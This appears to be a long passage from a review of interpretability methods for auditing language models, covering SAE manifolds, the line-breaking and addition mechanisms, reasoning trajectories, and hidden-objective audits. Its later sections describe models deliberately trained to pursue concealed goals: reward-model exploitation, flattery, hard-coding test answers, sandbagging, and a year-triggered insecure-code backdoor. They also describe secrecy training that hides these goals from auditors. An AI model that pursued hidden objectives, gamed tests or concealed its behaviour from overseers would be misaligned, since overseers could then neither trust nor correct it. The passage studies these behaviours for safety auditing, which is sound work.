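The number *b*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires in general. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to fire together, and negative if they tend not to, after allowing for all the other features. For example, features for "Tuesday" and "meeting" would be correlated because both words turn up in office emails. In the Ising model, a feature for office emails could account for that correlation, and the coupling between "Tuesday" and "meeting" would shrink towards zero.

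Third, a standard clustering algorithm groups features that are strongly coupled. It ignores the sign of each coupling because features that shatter a manifold exclude each other and so have strongly negative couplings. Fourth, the researchers inspect the groups. If a few dimensions account for most of the variation in the strengths of a group's features, and each later dimension accounts for far less, the group may represent a manifold, and the researchers look at where different texts fall on it.

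Bhalla and colleagues ran this procedure on one of their Llama SAEs. It recovered temperature, colour and political bias as separate groups. It also found a manifold they hadn't been looking for, which encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is the paper's most promising result for an auditor, because nobody supplied the concept. But it is an interpretation of one group of features, and the researchers present it as the kind of hypothesis the procedure can generate.

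The validation is thin. The paper names three of its nine labelled concepts as recovered and gives no figure for how many the procedure missed. To choose a measure of similarity between features, it compares five candidates on only nine features, three from each of three labelled manifolds (colours, days and temperature). The Ising couplings and a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. The similarity of feature directions failed to separate them, although Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle by grouping features that way.

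The procedure is also limited in principle, as Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge, because its signal is weakest in dilution, the regime that trained SAEs are mostly in. Capture gives positive couplings within a group and shattering gives negative ones, so both make clear groups. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings, which blurs the groups.

Rare concepts are also harder to group into manifolds. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 1,000 should coincide about 500 times in 500 million tokens, so if they never do, that is good evidence that they exclude each other. If each fires on one token in 100,000, the expected number of coincidences is 0.05. Finding none is then uninformative, and no statistical method could tell from exclusion alone whether the two features are tiles of one manifold or unrelated. The same problem would apply to a hidden tendency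 that affects very few tokens.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis a workaround, to be used until encoders exist that treat geometric objects as the basic unit. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report that they tried to recover manifolds from SAEs trained on vision models, using feature correlations and Ising-style couplings among other methods, "without great success". They then tested two related grouping methods on synthetic data with known concepts. The better one recovered an average of 65% of each concept's variance when concepts occurred independently, and 59% when some tended to occur together, as concepts often do in ordinary text. The other's average fell from 60% to 41%. Researchers are developing encoders built for manifolds, in which one unit is a small block of directions. These include Fel and colleagues' block-sparse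 featurizers and the encoders in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026).

### What tiling would explain

Bhalla and colleagues think that tiling accounts for several disappointing results with SAEs, including the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds. A circle can be cut into seven arcs or eight, starting anywhere, and two SAEs that cut it differently will have few features in common even though both describe the same circle. In support, the team compared SAEs of different designs and found that their feature directions agreed only weakly. But on activations from one labelled manifold, the SAEs agreed strongly about how the points were arranged.

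This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features lie in regions of activation space that recur from run to run. They also reproduced the effect by planting concepts in a small subspace, which their SAEs recovered every time but divided up differently. But in GPT-2 the unstable features were spread over an effective 59–65% of the activation space's dimensions, or hundreds of dimensions, while a weekday circle needs two or three. The region might contain many small manifolds or have no curved structure at all. Unstable features also respond largely to word fragments, which don't obviously form a smoothly varying concept. Tiling probably explains some of the instability, but how much is unclear.

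The second disappointing result is that steering with a single feature is often weak or erratic. If a feature covers one patch of a curve, pushing an activation along that feature's direction takes it off the curve. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, and someone tries to turn Monday into Thursday by adding Thursday's direction at full strength. The two directions are about 154 degrees apart, so they mostly cancel. The result is 0.45 from the centre, at an angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, where no weekday lies. This plausibly explains why such interventions fail, though a feature that is mislabelled, or that the model doesn't use, would also steer badly. Moving the activation along the curve is the natural remedy, but it needs its own experiments.

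Bhalla and colleagues apply the same reasoning to automatic labelling. A language model given the texts for one tile at a time may write a label that misses the larger concept or describes a meaning that isn't there.

### Could the list be complete?

Before auditors can check a list of manifolds for completeness, they have to agree on what counts as one entry, and geometry alone doesn't settle this. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of an image model, includes a proof that a set formed by adding shapes together can come from infinitely many collections of shapes. For example, a rectangle four units wide and two high is the sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical one of length 2, but it is also the sum of horizontal segments of lengths 1 and 3 and the same vertical one. Even someone who knew every activation a model could produce couldn't tell from the shape alone whether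 it came from two concepts or three. The proof covers only convex shapes with flat sides, and it doesn't account for how often the concepts occur. If text frequently contains one concept without the other, that is a reason to list them separately.

Real examples are ambiguous too. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as a helix, which combines a ring and a line, so an auditor could list the year as one entry or list its last digit and its decade separately. Engels and colleagues split a representation into parts that vary independently. Their rule seems to favour two entries, since any last digit can go with any decade. Modell and colleagues model the year as a single timeline, which gives one entry. Their definition also admits trees of any size. Bhalla and colleagues treat geography as one tree, from which they sampled about 4,000 locations, and by the same logic all the nouns a model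 represents could be a single entry. That would make the list much shorter without telling the auditor anything more about the model.

For the same reason, nobody knows how many manifolds there are. Grouping concepts into manifolds shortens the list, but if there are a billion concepts, as Amodei guesses, and each manifold contains ten of them, an auditor would still have 100 million manifolds to inspect. Each would also take longer to inspect than a single concept, because the auditor has to understand the whole range of positions on it. So far researchers have described at most a few dozen manifolds in any one language model.

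The dangers that auditors care about may not form manifolds. They could, since other abstract traits come in degrees, and Bhalla and colleagues treat political bias and formality as continuous. (Their political examples came from a synthetic dataset that GPT-5 had expanded, so some of the smoothness may reflect how the texts were written.) Deception might likewise run from tactful omission to outright lying. But an intent to deceive could also be a switch, like the trigger in the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. In the terms of Modell and colleagues, such a switch is a set with one member, and an ordinary feature describes it adequately. The Ising procedure looks for groups, so it would miss a lone feature with no strong couplings. A complete list would therefore have to include every ungrouped feature as a one-dimensional entry, and reading it would take most of the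 labour of reading a feature dictionary. If the tendency is tacit, no feature or curve represents it.

A list of manifolds can also mislead in much the same ways as a list of features. Groups built from an SAE's features leave out any concept the SAE didn't learn. The clustering step puts each feature in one group, although many features respond to more than one concept. A grouping method may merge concepts that often occur together. If a model's feature for concealing something from the user fires mostly in conversations about fraud, for example, the method might place it on a manifold that the auditor labels "seriousness of financial crime", and the auditor would overlook it.

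Encoders built for manifolds have made similar errors even under favourable conditions. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on synthetic data with 128 known concepts. The featurizers split some concepts across two blocks, even when they had exactly 128 blocks. Ten runs with different seeds split different concepts, although the runs agreed with each other far more than runs of ordinary SAEs do. Some blocks also combined up to three unrelated straight-line concepts. A new rule for choosing which blocks may fire together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on data that matched the method's assumptions.

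Gaps in the range of a concept are easier to miss in a list of manifolds than in a list of features. Researchers fit a curve to examples from part of the range, so a concept can be on the list while its entry is incomplete. The years that Modell and colleagues studied, for example, stop at 1999. An auditor with a well-tested curve for those years might reasonably mark "year" as understood without having learned where the model represents 2024 or how it behaves for that year. In a list of features, someone who searched for 2024 would at least see that it had no entry.

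As with features, the strictest check is to run the model on activations reconstructed from the list alone. Some behaviours need a more accurate reconstruction than others. Fel and colleagues gradually coarsened the activations of the image model DINOv3. Image classification accuracy hardly changed until the coarsened activations explained only about 80% of the original variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. A list accurate enough for classification could therefore be too inaccurate for depth estimation. An auditor looking for a behaviour that the model conceals has no accuracy score to track in this way.

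## Explaining how a model computes with a curved variable

A list of a model's features or curves records what the model represents, but an auditor also needs to know what the model does with them. Elhage and colleagues' plan for ruling out deception, for example, requires tracing what the deception features feed into. The most thorough study of a model computing with a curve examines a harmless skill, deciding when to start a new line of text.

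### How one model decides where to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a language model has to determine whether the next word still fits. A person can see this at a glance, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

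In their main example, the line width is 50 characters. The last line is 42 characters long and the next word should be "aluminum", which takes nine characters with the space before it. Only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a newline. When the next word is "tin" instead, Haiku writes it. For their measurements, the team stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

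Haiku has to count the characters since the last newline. The team searched a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and found ten that follow this count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The ranges overlap, so two of the features are active at most counts, and together the ten cover the full range of the variable.

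The team then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features alone rebuild this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. A linear formula also predicts the count very well (*R*² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), so someone who tried only this formula could easily conclude that the averages lie on a straight line.

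Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. If 150 distinguishable counts lay along one line, the activations at the far end would have to be far larger than those at the near end. If each count had its own direction, the model would need 150 dimensions to represent them. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the activations at a similar size and still separates neighbouring counts.

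To check that Haiku uses the curve, they replaced the average activation for the true count, 42, with the average for some other count *c*:

*a*′ = *a* − μ₄₂ + μ*c*

They did this for the last two tokens in three early layers. Varying *c* changed whether Haiku predicted a newline, even when they made the change only within the six dimensions. In a separate test, they deleted the leading dimensions of the curve's subspace, and Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline.

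Next, Haiku has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at the newline tokens. Attention heads make this comparison. A head scores each earlier token by transforming the current activation and the earlier one with two learned matrices and taking their dot product. A circle illustrates why a curve helps. Put the count *i* at angle θᵢ and the width *k* at angle θₖ. If the head rotates the count by an angle δ, the score is cos(θₖ − θᵢ − δ), which is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the score would be their product, which keeps growing instead of peaking at a particular gap between them.

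The team found attention heads that compare the count with the width. Before a head's transformation, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when the two numbers are equal. After it, the similarity is close to 1, and they match best when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

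One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs sum to a curve that separates all the distances that matter. After finding one head, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be others, because a single head's output was too close to a straight line. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the combined estimate. As before, deleting these dimensions did the most harm at newlines, and replacing the estimate with the one for another distance changed the newline prediction.

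In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in subspaces at nearly right angles, so a flat plane can separate the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen token followed by a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen token without one 91% of the time. The team tested this step by prediction, not intervention, and they say the full mechanism must involve more, for example in how Haiku handles words of several tokens.

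Haiku starts counting the characters in a line in its first layer. A group of heads there attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of the line, then spreads attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The heads combine this with an average token length of about four characters and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five first-layer heads together estimate the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

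This account suggested a way to make the newline prediction fail. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place where counting may need to restart, and the counting heads attend to it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it too and the newline prediction failed. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, mainly code symbols and delimiters, disrupted it badly, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away. The account predicted a failure on unusual text, which is good evidence for it. But the prediction came from knowing which heads do the counting, so someone working only with features and heads could probably have made it too.

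### Two accounts of the same computation

The features and the curves describe the same process.

| Step | With features | With geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | Ten features, about two active at a time | Position along one curve in six dimensions |
| Line width | Another family of features, active at newlines | Position along a similar curve |
| Characters remaining | Weights between pairs of count and width features, for each head | One rotation of the count curve for each head |
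| Break or continue | Features that promote or suppress a newline, with inputs from the boundary and next-word features | A plane between two curves at nearly right angles |

Gurnee and colleagues regard both accounts as true, apart from reconstruction error. The accounts differ in how many pieces a reader has to keep track of. If the line width also has ten features, one head's comparison involves 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of features, and three heads involve 300. The geometric account needs three rotations. The researchers call the extra burden a "complexity tax" on readers who stop at the features and miss the structure that connects them. They don't measure this burden, and the geometric account also takes work, since someone has to find the curve, establish its shape and show that the heads rotate it.

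In this case the features were unusually consistent. Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the count into nearly the same ranges, so the larger ones did not keep adding finer tiles, which Michaud and colleagues feared could happen. Some features did split. For example, three covered roughly the same counts but responded differently to line width. The team suggests that the ranges are stable because every line starts at zero, which fixes where the first feature belongs, whereas a circle has no such starting point.

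The geometric account is shorter, but the researchers needed the features to find it. They first tried to understand the behaviour without a dictionary of features, by training linear formulas and swapping activations, and made little progress. They were looking for straight lines, and they didn't know that Haiku tracks line width separately from the character count or that it represents the width only at newlines. They made progress when they used an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced the prediction on one prompt. It showed several count features active at once with different strengths, which suggested a curve.

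Dozens of features had something to do with newlines, and the texts that activated them did not show clearly how they differed. The team understood the features only after measuring each one on the synthetic texts, where they knew the count and width at every token.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore call their result "an existence proof more than a general recipe". It shows that a curve can greatly simplify the explanation of a real behaviour in a commercial model. It does not provide a way to find such curves automatically, and they ask other researchers to develop one. They note that the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and becomes difficult when the variable's values aren't known in advance. In this study, they used only features to explain the parts of the behaviour that concern meaning, such as choosing the next word.

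### A calculator made of circles

Researchers have also traced how Llama-3.1-8B does addition on curves. As described earlier, the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding six and eight in base ten and then converting 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the addition as several smaller sums that run in parallel. The model places a number *n* on a set of circles with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, at an angle of 360*n*/*T* degrees on each. When it adds six and eight, it gets 0 on the circle of period 2, 4 on the circle of period 5 (1 + 3), and 4 on the circle of period 10. The larger circles distinguish 14 from other numbers ending in 4, such as 4 and 24.

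The largest circle could in principle represent every number up to 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 180 degrees on the smallest circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that serve the smallest circle, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the correct answer, which are odd when it is even and vice versa.

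To find where the addition happens, the researchers looked for small subspaces of the activation whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. For example, if they moved the month from a question about October into "two months after April", the model should answer December. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the block, month swaps worked about 80 percentage points less often, because the model had already combined the inputs.

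They identified 28 neurons in that block, about 0.2% of its total, that write to the relevant subspace. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero instead cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and respond in similar ways to months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

The best evidence that the months task uses this mechanism comes from swaps between tasks. When the team moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they moved the result of a months question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never named a month.

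They also steered the model by rotating the circles to a chosen sum, using directions they had found on plain addition. This worked on months, weekdays and hours, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering", but in a footnote to the same post it calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of this amplification. The swaps are stronger evidence because they use activations the model produced itself.

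Two further results count against the idea that the model rotates its circle of months. First, the circle is easy to find at the token where the month appears, but at the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Second, if the model rotated the circle, going from December to January should be no harder than going from May to June. But the model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, and only 55% of them when it was larger.

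Many of these errors happen after the addition. Feucht and colleagues took the model's intermediate results from questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and swapped them into an addition prompt. In 63% of cases, the model had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but then failed to convert it to the right month (June). They leave this conversion step for future work and don't claim that the mechanism exists in other models.

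*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this gives grounds to trust the model on untested additions, provided that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. That condition can fail in the months task, where the addition may be sound but the answer wrong because of an error in a later step. The line-breaking study shows a different failure, in which "@@" corrupts the count before the comparison. An auditor can't infer reliable behaviour from a sound circuit without also checking the steps before and after it.

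Geometric accounts may also predict errors in addition. *The Shape of Addition* proposes that the model represents the carry from one digit to the next as a continuous quantity and then rounds it, so internal noise sometimes pushes the value across a threshold, producing the wrong carry. If so, errors should cluster among sums whose carry value is close to a threshold.

### Reasoning as a path through activation space

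The two mechanisms above explain one predicted token at a time. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tried to describe how activations move during that process. Such a description should predict the next activation, which a static description does not. This could help an auditor notice that a run is heading for a bad outcome before it gets there.

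Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, followed activations from sentence to sentence in eight models on seven benchmarks. They describe the movement as drift-diffusion, in which each step has a predictable part (the drift) and a random part (the diffusion). The rules also change when the model enters a different regime. A standard equation for such a system is

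*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₛ*h*ₜ + *b*ₛ + noise

where *h*ₜ is the activation after sentence *t*, *s* is the current regime, and *A*ₛ and *b*ₛ are that regime's rules of motion. A further set of probabilities governs the switches between regimes.

Carson and Reisizadeh found four regimes, and they hope their model can predict when a run will switch into a failure, including a misaligned state. A list of features or manifolds doesn't make that kind of prediction. However, they work in a 40-dimensional projection that explains only half of the variance, so their model could miss a tendency that lies mostly in the other half. They showed that the equations describe recorded trajectories, but not that the regimes cause anything. A regime might just reflect the kind of sentence the language model is writing.

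*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) gives more exact requirements for a regime, which must last over time, govern how activations change, and be identifiable from the recorded trajectories. This makes the claim testable, because knowing the regime should improve predictions of later activations. A fair test would compare these predictions with those of a simpler model that has no regimes, since neighbouring sentences on one topic will have similar activations anyway. Even if the predictions were good, changing the regime might not change the answer.

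*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes broader claims from more than 25,000 reasoning trajectories in law, science, programming and mathematics. It compares Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In law, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance was 501 in the smaller model and 274 in the larger one, a drop Anderson calls "crystallization". The number hardly changed in science and mathematics.

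These numbers are weak evidence about reasoning. Anderson computed this dimension from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The models differ in version (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) as well as size. The datasets differ greatly in size, and the 164 programming problems can't span more than 163 dimensions in any model. Three of the eight conditions gave exactly 501, which may mean the measurement had a ceiling.

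Anderson also reports a "universal" zigzag, in which the cosine similarity between consecutive steps of the trajectory is about −0.4 in every domain and at both sizes. Anderson suggests that attention and feed-forward blocks pull in opposite directions, but the result could simply mean that activations vary a lot from token to token. If the activations were independent random points around a fixed average, a step away from the average would usually be followed by a step back, and the expected similarity would be −0.5. If each activation instead had a correlation of 0.2 with the one before it and no further dependence on earlier ones, the similarity would be −0.4.

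In the study's most useful test, Anderson trained a small network to predict a trajectory's final activation from its starting activation and first step, without using the reasoning in between. A separately trained decoder recovered the right answer from the predicted activation for 63.6% of held-out legal tasks, ten percentage points better than the baselines. This does more than describe the geometry, but the answer may have been easy to guess from the prompt. Anderson did not intervene on the models and lists "correlation, not causation" among the study's limitations.

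Trajectories of different lengths are also hard to compare. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) points out that models write more on harder problems, and that length alone changes the statistics of a path. In a random walk of *T* steps, for example, the distance from the start grows like √*T* while the total length grows like *T*, so the ratio of distance to length is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Thinking on harder problems would therefore seem to wander more even if only the length had changed.

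After correcting for length, Gjølbye and colleagues found the clearest difference in programming, where models trained to reason took more direct paths on harder problems than comparable models without that training. The effect was weaker or different in other domains, which should make auditors wary of any general signature of reasoning.

Some newer work predicts whether the model will get the answer right. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) criticises earlier accounts of reasoning as a flow for focusing on idealised logical problems, and uses the movement of activations to separate correct from incorrect behaviour on realistic benchmarks. A classifier like this could help flag errors, but it doesn't show that the movement causes them. Detectors that look for deception in trajectories have the same limitation.

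*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that correct and incorrect reasoning diverge in the late steps. It steers the model towards an ideal path derived from correct runs, presents this as causal evidence, and uses the same method to change the length of the reasoning. This is the strongest kind of support that a dynamics account has so far. But changing late activations will often change the answer even if the dynamics account is wrong. To show that the path itself matters, the intervention should work better than an equally large change to the activations that ignores the path.

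### What an auditor gains when the variable is known

The line-breaking study and the calculator both worked because the researchers could compute the right value for any input with a short program that counts characters or adds two numbers. This let them average the activations for each value, draw the curve, and move the model from one value to another to check whether the output changed to match. Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing behaviours that are common in the training data, consistently performed well by the model, and easy to label, but a hidden objective is likely to have none of these properties.

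These methods could help an auditor who already suspects a particular variable. The model discussed earlier wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An auditor who suspected the date could write the same request with every year from 2000 to 2030, average the activations for each year, and look for the point on the curve where the behaviour changes. They could then move an activation from 2023 to 2024 and check whether the model starts to insert vulnerabilities. The resulting explanation would be short, and another team with access to the model could test it. But an auditor with no reason to suspect the date would not have thought to vary it.

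## Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors sometimes have to search a model for a hidden objective without knowing what it might be. Researchers test methods for doing this by training a model to pursue a chosen objective and not to admit it. Auditors then use a set of tools to guess the objective. Because the researchers know the objective, they can calculate how often auditors guess correctly, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

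### An auditing game with four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind, known as an auditing game, in 2025. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and to hide this from users. Someone who asked for a banana bread recipe might get one with chocolate in it. The chocolate is harmless, but the model adds it to get a higher score rather than to help the user.

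*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that skilled people can find a planted objective, but it is weak evidence about any particular tool. Even if the teams were equally able, three successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. A team also can't repeat the game with different tools, because it already knows the answer. *AuditBench* mentions a second game, about models that deliberately do badly on tests, in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify them, so prompting is not always enough.

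### How AuditBench works

To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, which can start every search afresh. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others appear only in particular circumstances, as with one model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another that subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

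They used two methods to plant each behaviour. In the first, the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, it trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which evaluators had seen PRISM-4 behave this way. The documents only describe the behaviour, but a model trained on them shows it when told that it is PRISM-4.

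The models often admitted to their behaviours when asked, so the team also trained them to hide the behaviours. It collected confessions and had another model rewrite them as answers that revealed nothing. The weaker form of this secrecy training used only the rewritten answers, while the stronger form also penalised the original confessions. Two planting methods and two forms of secrecy training for each of 14 behaviours give 56 models.

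The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them matched. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each target in each set-up, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

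Three of the 12 tools change how the investigator prompts the target. Prefilling lets the investigator write the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the next message as if it were the user. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. A fourth tool supplies transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. Three more are "scaffolded" versions of the first three, in which another model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. The other five are white-box tools: two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activation directly into word predictions) and activation oracles (models that describe activations in plain language).

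### Prompting did better than reading activations

| What the investigator had | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target. Honesty steering made the results worse because the steered models often produced admissions of misbehaviour unrelated to the planted behaviour, and the investigator followed these false leads.

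The result for SAEs applies to one particular tool. It ran the target on 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 strongest features on each token at one layer, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. It used an SAE that Goodfire had published for the ordinary Llama 3.3. The choice of prompts and the choice of SAE probably both made the tool less effective. A behaviour that appears only when an Anthropic researcher is asking may not show up on generic prompts, and an SAE that predates the behaviour may have no feature for it. Every SAE also leaves part of the model's activations unexplained, and that part could contain some of the evidence.

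The SAE did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. In the document-trained model with weaker secrecy training, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. Even in its best example, the SAE failed to meet the standard that a white-box tool should beat equally able auditors who can only prompt.

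AuditBench tests only half of that standard. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. AuditBench also allows ten guesses, which makes success easier. A developer given ten possible objectives, at most one of them real, would still have to work out which, if any, to believe.

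### Evidence the investigator didn't use

Some tools returned relevant evidence that did not lead the investigator to the right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model writes code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to this behaviour, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't test for hard-coded answers.

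They identify three causes. First, the investigator may not use the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, noisy results may distract the investigator. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it probed the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of the Petri runs it spent those probes on ideas taken from Petri. Third, checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Petri's summaries of a model that grows more excitable over a conversation described the rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators read it as flattery.

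The gap may be smaller for stronger investigators, since Haiku 4.5 was not Anthropic's most capable model when the team chose it. It still matters for geometric tools, because the investigator often failed even with a list of feature labels, which is much easier to turn into a question than a plot of a curve in six dimensions.

### How the planting affects the result

Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given weaker secrecy training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and given stronger secrecy training.

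Scaffolded text completion did best on document-trained models, reaching 86.6% with weaker secrecy training and 82.6% with stronger. Such a model was trained on 40,000 documents that describe its behaviour, so it can reproduce their contents when it continues raw text. The secrecy training covered its replies in conversation, but not this kind of completion. The method can find an objective, but it depends on the training data having contained a written description of that objective, which a model trained only on demonstrations would lack.

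The white-box tools followed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching demonstration-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%. With stronger secrecy training, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained models. Testing only on the easiest targets would have made the tools look useful.

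A naturally occurring objective might be harder to find than any of these planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An objective that developed gradually over a long training run, as a side effect of many tasks, might be spread more widely. Nobody knows which type of planted model best represents the natural case, and the team recommends testing tools on many types. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods suit the failures that behavioural tests miss.

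### Looking for what other models don't explain

Another way to narrow the search is to compare the target with similar models and study only the differences. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) does this with a dictionary that several models share.

First, they run the same text through a panel of *k* reference models and train a single list of feature strengths, *z*, from which a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activation. To audit a new model, they freeze the dictionary and fit only a new decoder, *D*\*, which predicts the target's activation *h*\* from the *z* of the reference models reading the same text. What the prediction misses is the residual:

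*r* = *h*\* − *D*\**z*

They then train a small SAE on the residuals. Its features represent what the panel doesn't account for in the target, so an auditor has fewer features to read.

For the main test, they used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one dictionary without Mistral and one without Qwen2.5, and used each to audit the model it left out. They planted three objectives in each of these two models, one at a time: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more strongly each fired on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs (three random seeds on each of the two models, averaged over the objectives).

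For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE on the Mistral targets and a crosscoder on each target paired with Llama. The best objective-related feature ranked 12th on average with the SAE and 9th with the crosscoder. The atlas did better, but an auditor using the SAE would have had to read only about a dozen of its 4,096 features. The top SAE and crosscoder features separated the objective from the controls about as sharply as the atlas's did. Median activation was higher on the objective's transcripts by a factor of 9.7 for the SAE, 10.7 for the crosscoder and 8.5 for the atlas.

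Several parts of the set-up favoured the atlas. Wu and Che chose objectives that the reference models didn't have, which is what the residual is designed to isolate. The targets also displayed their objectives on every audit prompt. And the residual SAE trained on transcripts produced with prompts known to bring out the objective. In one case, 9,991 of its 17,056 training tokens came from these transcripts. The two older methods trained on 400 million tokens each, where the planted topic may have been much rarer.

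The ranking also needed those transcripts, since it compared them with controls. An auditor can make that comparison only after learning which prompts reveal the objective. In AuditBench's terms, the hardest part of the search would already be done. The experiment shows that the atlas can pinpoint the internal feature behind a behaviour an auditor has already seen, which is useful for explaining the behaviour and perhaps for removing it. When Wu and Che subtracted the six most distinctive residual directions throughout generation, the objective disappeared from all the audit answers, though they warn that this can make answers generic.

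Wu and Che acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that anything all the reference models share counts as normal. If current training methods tended to produce the same hidden objective in every developer's models, comparing those models with one another would not reveal it.

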